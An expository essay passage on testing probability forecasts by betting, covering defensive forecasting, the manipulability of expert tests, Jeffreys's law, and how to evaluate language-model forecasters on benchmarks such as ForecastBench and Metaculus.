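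Suppose instead that Skeptic buys one ticket if p is below 0.5 and sells one if it is 0.5 or more. No forecast makes this bet zero. But Forecaster can keep Skeptic's expected gain small by tossing a fair coin to choose between 0.49 and 0.50, provided that Reality decides the weather without seeing the toss. If it rains, Skeptic is equally likely to gain 0.51 or lose 0.50. If it stays dry, he is equally likely to lose 0.49 or gain 0.50. His expected gain is 0.005 either way, and Forecaster can make it as small as she likes by moving the two forecasts closer together.

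Vovk and Shafer proved the general result with von Neumann's minimax theorem. Whatever strategy Skeptic announces each round, Forecaster can randomise his forecasts so that Skeptic almost surely doesn't become infinitely rich. In *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007), Vovk derived this from the continuous case by smoothing Skeptic's bet across neighbouring forecasts to remove its jumps. He also showed that when the outcome is rain or no rain, Forecaster can do this by randomising between just two forecasts each round.

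The coin toss must be secret, because Dawid's rule works again if whoever decides the outcome sees the forecast first. The calibration error then never falls below 50 percent, by the measure in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022). Voters and investors may react to a published forecast, unlike the weather.

### Passing without knowledge

Economists have mostly treated these results as bad news for anyone who tests experts. An agent who knows only the test, in the summary of Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, may need no knowledge of the process that produces the data. The argument has four premises:

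1. The test is fair to the truth. Whatever process produces the outcomes, a forecaster who announces its conditional probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε.
2. The verdict depends only on the forecasts issued and the outcomes observed, as the weak prequential principle requires.
3. The forecaster knows the test in advance and may randomise.
4. The assessor can't rule out any process beforehand.

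For any δ above zero, a forecaster who knows nothing about the process can pass the test with probability at least 1 − ε − δ on every sequence of outcomes. Such a test is called manipulable.

The proof for tests of fixed length again uses a minimax argument, treating the test as a game that the forecaster wins if she passes and nature wins if she fails. If nature had to reveal its process first, the forecaster would announce that process's probabilities and pass with probability at least 1 − ε, by the first premise. By the minimax theorem, the order of moves makes almost no difference. So a single randomized strategy does about as well against every process, including those that produce one fixed sequence with certainty.

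Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) gave the first result of this kind, a randomised forecaster that passes the calibration test with probability 1 on every infinite sequence. Alvaro Sandroni extended the conclusion in 2003 to any test of fixed length that satisfies the premises. Shmaya's *Many inspections are manipulable* (2008) extended it to infinite records for every test that is a Borel function, which covers any rule one could write down in practice. Non-Borel tests can resist manipulation, but Shmaya needs the axiom of choice to construct one.

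Suppose an assessor offers a forecaster a contract that pays her 1 but fines her 10 if she fails a test, and the test rejects the truth 5 percent of the time. A forecaster who knows the process expects 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and signs. An ignorant forecaster who can keep her risk of failing to 6 percent expects at least 0.4, however the weather turns out, and also signs. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, use a contract of this form to argue that a manipulable test can't distinguish informed forecasters from ignorant ones.

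They also construct a test that can, if the forecaster hands over her whole joint distribution P at the start. The assessor fixes a list of sequences that contains a continuation of every finite past. He cuts each listed sequence off at a point where P gives very little total probability to the other sequences that begin the same way. He rejects P if the actual weather is not on the list but still matches one of these beginnings however small he makes that probability. If P is correct, the probability of rejection is zero. But an ignorant forecaster who picks P at random, by any method, is certain to fail on every sequence outside a topologically negligible set.

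To find the cut-off points, the assessor needs P's probabilities along sequences that never occur, so the test breaks the weak principle. By Shmaya's theorem, any Borel test of one-step-ahead forecasts that resists manipulation must also break the principle, as long as the other three premises hold. But breaking it doesn't guarantee that a test resists manipulation. Shmaya reports that Olszewski and Sandroni had already proved that tests that may use forecasts for unrealised pasts up to the moment of rejection are manipulable too. He gives a resistant test of another kind, in which the expert repeatedly forecasts a single event that only the infinite future can settle.

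So the weak principle has a drawback, but a practical assessor would probably not give up much to avoid it. A weather forecaster has no joint distribution to submit. Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that their test is likely to catch an ignorant expert, or confidently advocate its use. Even under their test, an ignorant expert can make herself almost certain to pass if the true process is on a finite list she has in mind.

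Relaxing the fourth premise helps only in theory. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A prequential test for exchangeable theories*, assume that everyone knows the process to be exchangeable, meaning that the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability. Such a process behaves like a coin with an unknown bias. An infinite record reveals the bias, and the forecasts reveal exactly what the forecaster initially believed about it. This makes a resistant test possible within the weak principle, but no such test exists for a finite record, however long.

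### Good forecasts or a bad test?

Vovk and Shafer take the opposite view of the same mathematics. They see the 2005 theorem as a method for making good forecasts, because the outcomes will look like random events with the announced probabilities, relative to the tests that Forecaster defends against. Someone deciding whether to move a wedding indoors can use a reliable 30 percent chance of rain regardless of how it was produced. Olszewski and Sandroni agree that the result is positive for a forecaster who wants to be calibrated. They object, also correctly, that passing the tests doesn't show an assessor whether the forecaster has information the assessor lacks, which is a different question from whether the forecasts are good.

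An assessor of this kind can still make the third premise fail by keeping Skeptic's strategy secret, which the original game allows because Skeptic bets after the forecast. Secrecy helps because no forecaster can manipulate every fair test at once, although any one of them is manipulable. Drawing a test at random does not provide enough secrecy if the forecaster knows the distribution it is drawn from. Lehrer (2001) showed, in *Any Inspection is Manipulable*, that when the assessor draws a calibration test this way, the forecaster can pass almost every test in the distribution. Olszewski and Sandroni have a similar result for prequential tests in general.

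Skeptic can also use information that Forecaster lacks. If he has seen tonight's satellite picture and she hasn't, his bet depends on the picture, so she can't work out which forecast would reduce his bet to zero. His profits are then evidence that she lacked useful information, but not that she misused the information she had.

### Jeffreys's law

The assessor can also compare the forecaster with a rival. Suppose one forecaster repeatedly gives a 0.8 probability of rain and another gives 0.3 for the same days. Skeptic bets against each of them, with a separate starting capital of 1, and bases his bets on a compromise forecast of about 0.567. He calculates it by taking the geometric mean of the two probabilities of rain, doing the same for a dry day, and scaling the results to add up to 1.

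| | Capital against 0.8 | Capital against 0.3 | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet day | × 0.709 | × 1.890 | × 1.34 |
| Dry day | × 2.165 | × 0.619 | × 1.34 |

The product of the two capitals grows by the same factor whatever the weather. After 20 such days it is about 345, so at least one of the capitals must be about 18.6 or more. If the forecasters keep disagreeing this much, at least one of them will eventually fail the test.

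Dawid named this phenomenon Jeffreys's law in 1984, after a remark by the geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys that Dawid admitted to distorting. In *Jeffreys's law for general games of prediction*, Dawid and Vovk (2009) look for versions of it in games that score forecasts by absolute or squared error. In *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, Vovk (2023) uses the geometric mean to prove it for forecasters who each day announce probabilities for the whole future. Either their forecasts converge, or Skeptic becomes infinitely rich against at least one of them. Vovk knows of no finite-record version for such long-term forecasts.

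Dawid built a theory of probability on this agreement. He argued in 1985 that if all forecasters who stay calibrated on every computable selection of days must converge, then the values they agree on can count as the correct, objective probabilities for that sequence. The theory doesn't require repeated trials of the same event, as frequency theories do. But the objective values depend on the information the forecasters use. Someone who sees only past tosses of a fair coin should say 0.5, while someone who can peek at each coin after it lands should say 0 or 1.

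The result that forecasters who pass must agree and the result that an ignorant forecaster can pass concern different sets of tests. As Olszewski and Sandroni stress, a forecaster who defends only against calibration bets can end up far from the true probabilities. The bet in the table would then ruin either her or her better-informed rival, and she has no defence against it unless she sees the rival's forecast first. If she does, she brings the bet to zero by copying that forecast, so the two agree. If her tests instead include bets on many rules for predicting rain from the record, her forecasts move towards those of the successful rules, and she is no longer ignorant by the time she has passed.

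Jeffreys's law doesn't guarantee that any forecaster will pass the tests. Belot's argument also covers all computable forecasters, so on the same sequence, if it is typical in his topological sense, every one of them fails calibration on either its high or its low forecasts. Lehrer notes that a single method can pass all the computable calibration tests, but no computer could carry it out.

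## Judging the forecasts of learning systems

A language model can give a probability for a future event. Developers often wrap the model in a program that looks up the day's news first, so the same question may get a different answer tomorrow. Nobody can supply the joint distribution behind these answers, because it would have to cover every news story that might appear. It would also have to cover models that don't exist yet, since the developer may retrain or replace the system between questions.

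A weather forecaster is in much the same position. Vovk (2023), in *The diachronic Bayesian*, notes that the UK Met Office receives data from stations around the globe, so yesterday's rain is only part of what it learns overnight. A forecaster may also change a probability by doing more computation on old data. An assessor can feed a language model invented news to see what it would have forecast, but can't do this with next month's version. The prequential principle doesn't require the assessor to know what a forecaster would have said if events had gone differently. Shafer points out that the betting game applies unchanged to forecasts from a neural network, because no player has to follow a strategy fixed in advance.

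### Testing by betting

Shafer turns the game into a statistical test with a single rule. The bettor starts with one unit of capital and may never risk more than that. The larger his capital at the end, the stronger the evidence against the forecaster. The test judges only how well the probabilities predict, relative to what the bettor knows and can do, whether they are objective, subjective or something else.

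A bettor may stake only the capital left from earlier bets, so he can't add money after a loss. He must report his final capital, not its peak. By Ville's inequality, someone who decides beforehand to stop at 20 can report 20 if he gets there. But if he reaches 20, keeps betting and falls to 3, he must report 3. If he runs several accounts against the same forecaster, he must compare their total final capital with their total starting capital. Three accounts that start with 1 each and end with 12, 0.3 and 0.2 have multiplied the money by about 4.2, not by 12.

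The bettor can look at the results so far before deciding whether to continue, and even what to test next. Shafer calls this optional continuation. He contrasts it with standard tests, which can mislead when experimenters make such decisions as results come in. For example, in the 1930s Joseph Rhine's laboratory tested people for extrasensory perception, stopped with each subject once the success rate looked significant, and then combined the results. With the betting rule, an assessor who has 6 units after betting on 100 of a model's forecasts can commission another 100 questions, on a subject nobody had considered at the start, and begin betting on them with those 6 units.

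For a stream of yes/no questions, the procedure is:

1. Fix the question and the source that will settle it, and record the system's probability before anyone can know the outcome.
2. Choose a bet using only the forecasts issued so far and information already available.
3. When the question resolves, update the capital and use what remains for the next bet.
4. Report the final capital across all accounts and questions.

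Vovk (2023), in *Logic of subjective probability*, suggests interpreting Skeptic's capital on a scale that Harold Jeffreys devised for a related purpose. Capital between about 3.2 and 10 is substantial evidence against the forecaster, 10 to 31.6 is strong, 31.6 to 100 is very strong, and anything above 100 is decisive. The 32.7 that Skeptic earned against the forecaster who kept announcing 0.7 is barely enough to count as very strong. Capital below 1 is no evidence against the forecaster, but it may only mean that Skeptic bet badly or that the system's developer knew the betting rule.

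### What can void the result

Some evaluations use questions about events that have already happened, to avoid waiting for outcomes. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes a benchmark of this kind, which gives each system an archive of what was public on a past date. The archive can't remove what a model learned in training, so the benchmark requires forecast dates later than the models' training cutoffs. A model that has seen the outcome can put nearly all its probability on the right answer, and Skeptic's losses will then look like evidence of skill. Conversely, if Skeptic takes his bets from a newer model that has seen the outcomes, his profits are not evidence against the older model's forecasts.

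Vovk warns that the record must be complete and must follow a protocol specified in advance. Suppose a system gives a probability of 0.5 to each of 40 questions, half of which resolve yes, and Skeptic always bets as if the probability were 0.6. If he starts with a capital of 1, he ends with 0.44. If someone then discards ten of the questions that resolved no, perhaps because their wording now seems ambiguous, his final capital becomes 4.1. Choosing the betting rule after seeing the outcomes has a similar effect.

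One event may settle many questions. Suppose ten questions about a country's policies next year all depend on one election, and a system gives each a probability of 0.5. Skeptic starts with capital 1, backs 0.8 every time and treats the questions as ten rounds. Each yes multiplies his capital by 1.6, so he ends with about 110 if the election goes his way. If the system is right about the election, this happens with probability 1/2, but under Ville's inequality the probability would be at most 1 in 110. The inequality fails because the ten forecasts are not one-step-ahead. After the first answer, the system would have moved the other nine close to 0 or 1. Skeptic should instead place all ten bets at once, with a tenth of his capital on each, which would leave him with 1.6 if the election goes his way.

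### Comparing two systems

Skeptic can also use system A's forecasts as the rival forecasts in his bets against system B. His capital is then a product of ratios, A's probability of each outcome over B's, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log capital = Σ log(A's probability of the outcome) − Σ log(B's probability of the outcome).

Each sum is a log score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, so log capital is the difference between the two systems' log scores.

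If betting with A's forecasts against B's produces a large capital, that discredits B but doesn't show that A forecasts well. Suppose A announces 0.7 on each of the forty days, twenty of them wet, and B announces 0.9. Betting with A's forecasts against B turns 1 into about 23 million, but Skeptic earned 32.7 by betting against these same forecasts from A. Shafer also uses contests of this kind between probability distributions purely to describe data. The winners describe the data better than their rivals, but Shafer doesn't suggest that any of the distributions generated the data.

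Many evaluations instead use the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows how much the choice of score can matter. In its example, 50 questions have a base rate of 50 percent and another 50 concern rare events with a base rate of 5 percent. A forecaster who answers every rare-event question perfectly but knows only the base rate for the others has an average score of about 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the base rate for the rare events, but improves the score on the other questions from 0.25 to 0.15, has a better average of about 0.1.

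The second forecaster's improvement over the base rates is about twice the first's by Brier score. If she achieves this with calibrated forecasts of 82 and 18 percent, her improvement by log score is only about 9 percent larger than the first's. The paper recommends reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration, which is sensible because a ranking by any one of them depends on the mix of questions.

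Betting with A's forecasts also doesn't show which of two imperfect systems is better on average. Suppose a fair coin toss settles each question, A always says 0.6 and B always says 0.4, so neither is better. Each yes multiplies Skeptic's capital by 1.5 and each no divides it by 1.5. After 100 questions, the probability that he has more than 20 times his starting capital is about 24 percent. If he does, he can correctly reject B's forecasts, since the true probability is 0.5, but he would be wrong to conclude that A's are better.

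*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) constructs a running confidence interval for the average difference between the two forecasters' scores. The interval stays valid however often the assessor looks at it and whenever she stops. Related tests in the paper assess whether one forecaster outperforms the other on average, not whether it does so every time. The methods also use a game-theoretic framework and avoid unverifiable assumptions about how the forecasts and outcomes arose. An assessor would want this comparison when choosing between two systems, and the betting test when deciding whether to rely on a particular system's probabilities.

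### Forecasts that resolve late

Most questions people ask a forecasting system take more than a day to resolve, so the problem of week-ahead forecasts that Dawid raised with Vovk and Shafer matters here. Vovk wrote *The diachronic Bayesian* partly in response, and his solution comes from finance.

A futures contract on rain this Friday pays 1 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. Until then, Forecaster announces a new price every day, which is her current probability of rain. If Skeptic holds f contracts when the price moves from F to F′, he gains f(F′ − F), which is a loss if negative. For example, if Skeptic has sold one contract (f = −1) and the forecast falls from 0.6 to 0.3 overnight, he gains 0.3 the next morning, without waiting for Friday. Each revision is the outcome of a bet on the previous forecast, so a long-range forecast becomes a chain of one-step-ahead forecasts. The 2024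 version of *The diachronic Bayesian* describes the same bets as tickets that Skeptic buys at one day's prices and sells at the next day's.

The gain of 0.3 carried a risk. Forecaster might have been waiting for a report that was equally likely to move her forecast to 0.3 or to 0.9. Her first price of 0.6 was then right, because it is the average of the two, and the seller would have lost 0.3 if the forecast had risen to 0.9. Vovk proves that, as long as the forecasts give no possible outcome probability zero, any sequence of forecasts and outcomes could have come, with positive probability, from someone who correctly updated on information nobody else saw. If Skeptic had a bet that could never lose and that gained on this sequence, its expected gain under that person's probabilities would be positive, but the bets are fair, so the expected gain is zero. Revisions alone therefore never give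 Skeptic a riskless gain, however erratic they look.

A system's forecasts can give Skeptic what Vovk calls an "almost gratis gain" before the event resolves. Suppose the forecast for a distant event alternates between 0.6 and 0.3 every night. Skeptic sells at 0.6 and buys at 0.3, each time trading as many contracts as he can without risking debt. A fall multiplies his capital by 1.75 and a rise doubles it, so after four nights he has 12.25 times what he started with. A bettor who suspects that a model's answers vary from run to run, with no news to justify it, can test this by specifying such a strategy in advance. The test only works if the system forecasts the same question repeatedly, because otherwise Skeptic has no later price at which to close his position and his money stays tied up until the outcome.

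Vovk also examines how well someone can do by acting on long-range forecasts. Suppose a decision maker uses forecasts covering the next K days and each day picks the action with the lowest expected loss, on a scale from 0 to 1. After N days, either her total loss exceeds that of any rival course of action by less than 2√(KN ln(1/ε)), or a suitable betting strategy has turned Skeptic's initial capital of 1 into at least 1/ε. For week-ahead forecasts over 10,000 days, with ε = 0.01, her excess loss averages less than about 0.11 a day unless Skeptic's capital reaches 100. Vovk's interpretation assumes that her decisions don't affect the forecasts or the outcomes.

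### Two evaluations from 2026

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, consists of questions about events that haven't happened yet. According to Epoch AI, some questions come from prediction markets, and automated templates generate others from databases such as Yahoo! Finance. The human reference group consists of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. An earlier update from the Forecasting Research Institute, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put their lead over LLMs at 0.017 Brier points and extrapolated that LLMs would match them in November 2026.

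Parity probably came sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports July 2026 results in which several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In one-sided tests of whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters, the best system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. In preliminary results, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the questions generated from databases.

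Because the forecasts precede the outcomes, the answers can't leak into training, and each score uses only forecasts that a system issued. The comparison with people is further from Dawid's principle. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and answered none of the same questions as the latest models. To compare them, the institute adjusts scores for difficulty, in effect estimating how well the superforecasters would have done on questions they never saw. It acknowledges that these estimates become less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

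Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* makes the same criticism. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest here, but the criticism is correct. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a respondent adds that with new systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human mark by chance. Shafer's rule about adding up all accounts guards against this kind of selection.

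The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the extrapolation. Between January and April 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. The organisers hid the professionals' forecasts so that no bot could copy them. They combined the forecasts of the ten bots that had done best on the other questions. This team scored 1.25 points per question below the professionals, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.87 points below to 2.37 above. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been about 20 points. The professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions, but many of the bot team's wins were by larger margins. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of only 0.26 points for the following season, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.935).

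This comparison meets the weak principle well because it uses only issued forecasts and observed outcomes, and both sides answered the same questions. It is not a betting test, because nobody could have bet with the bot team's forecasts from the start. The organisers picked that team using results that arrived over the same months as the outcomes of the 99 questions. The confidence interval also relies on a standard statistical approximation, which is less trustworthy if one event influences several questions.

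Both evaluations compare the systems' accuracy with people's, and neither reports how much a bettor could have won against a system. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* notes that an overconfident forecaster can still have a good Brier score if it gives higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. But someone who has to weigh a probability against costs needs the probability itself to be right.

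### When conditions change

Lu (2026) argues in *One Probability, Two Roles* that sequential validity alone does not justify reading a system's 70 percent forecasts to mean that the events happen 70 percent of the time, even after the system has passed these tests. A system can be perfectly consistent by its own probability distribution while the outcomes follow a different one. Even when forecasts are correct under the real distribution, the frequencies may not converge.

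Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.2 for ten days, then 0.8 for 100 days, then 0.2 for 1,000, and so on, with each stretch ten times as long as the last. A forecaster who announces the true chance every day is calibrated, and no betting strategy has a positive expected gain against her. But the overall share of wet days keeps swinging between about 0.25 and 0.75, so her record contains no stable frequency of rain to project into the future.

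Lu accepts that, if the forecasts are correct, outcomes will match them in the long run within any fixed range of forecasts that keeps recurring. But correctness doesn't guarantee that the range will recur. Lu therefore asks anyone making a frequency claim to state which information and event it concerns, which distribution produced the forecasts and which governs the outcomes, and what stays fixed when the situation repeats. For a language model, that would include the version, the mix of questions, and whether people change their behaviour in response to its forecasts. A betting test is still just as good evidence about the forecasts in the record, but a good record for one version on one set of questions needs a further assumption before it supports a claim about the next version or set of questions.

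Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives examples where the extension is doubtful. He accepts that AI systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions. But they did significantly worse when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chances of a stock market crash. Good forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, and AI did solve one. A bettor who had staked everything on that question at those odds would have multiplied his money by 20, but choosing that question now relies on hindsight.

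Conditional questions are also harder to test, because a bet on one is called off if the condition doesn't occur. A causal question, such as whether the election result itself would cause the crash, never has an observable outcome, since nobody sees the same year with the other party in power. The institute is trying to avoid this problem with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and watch what happens.
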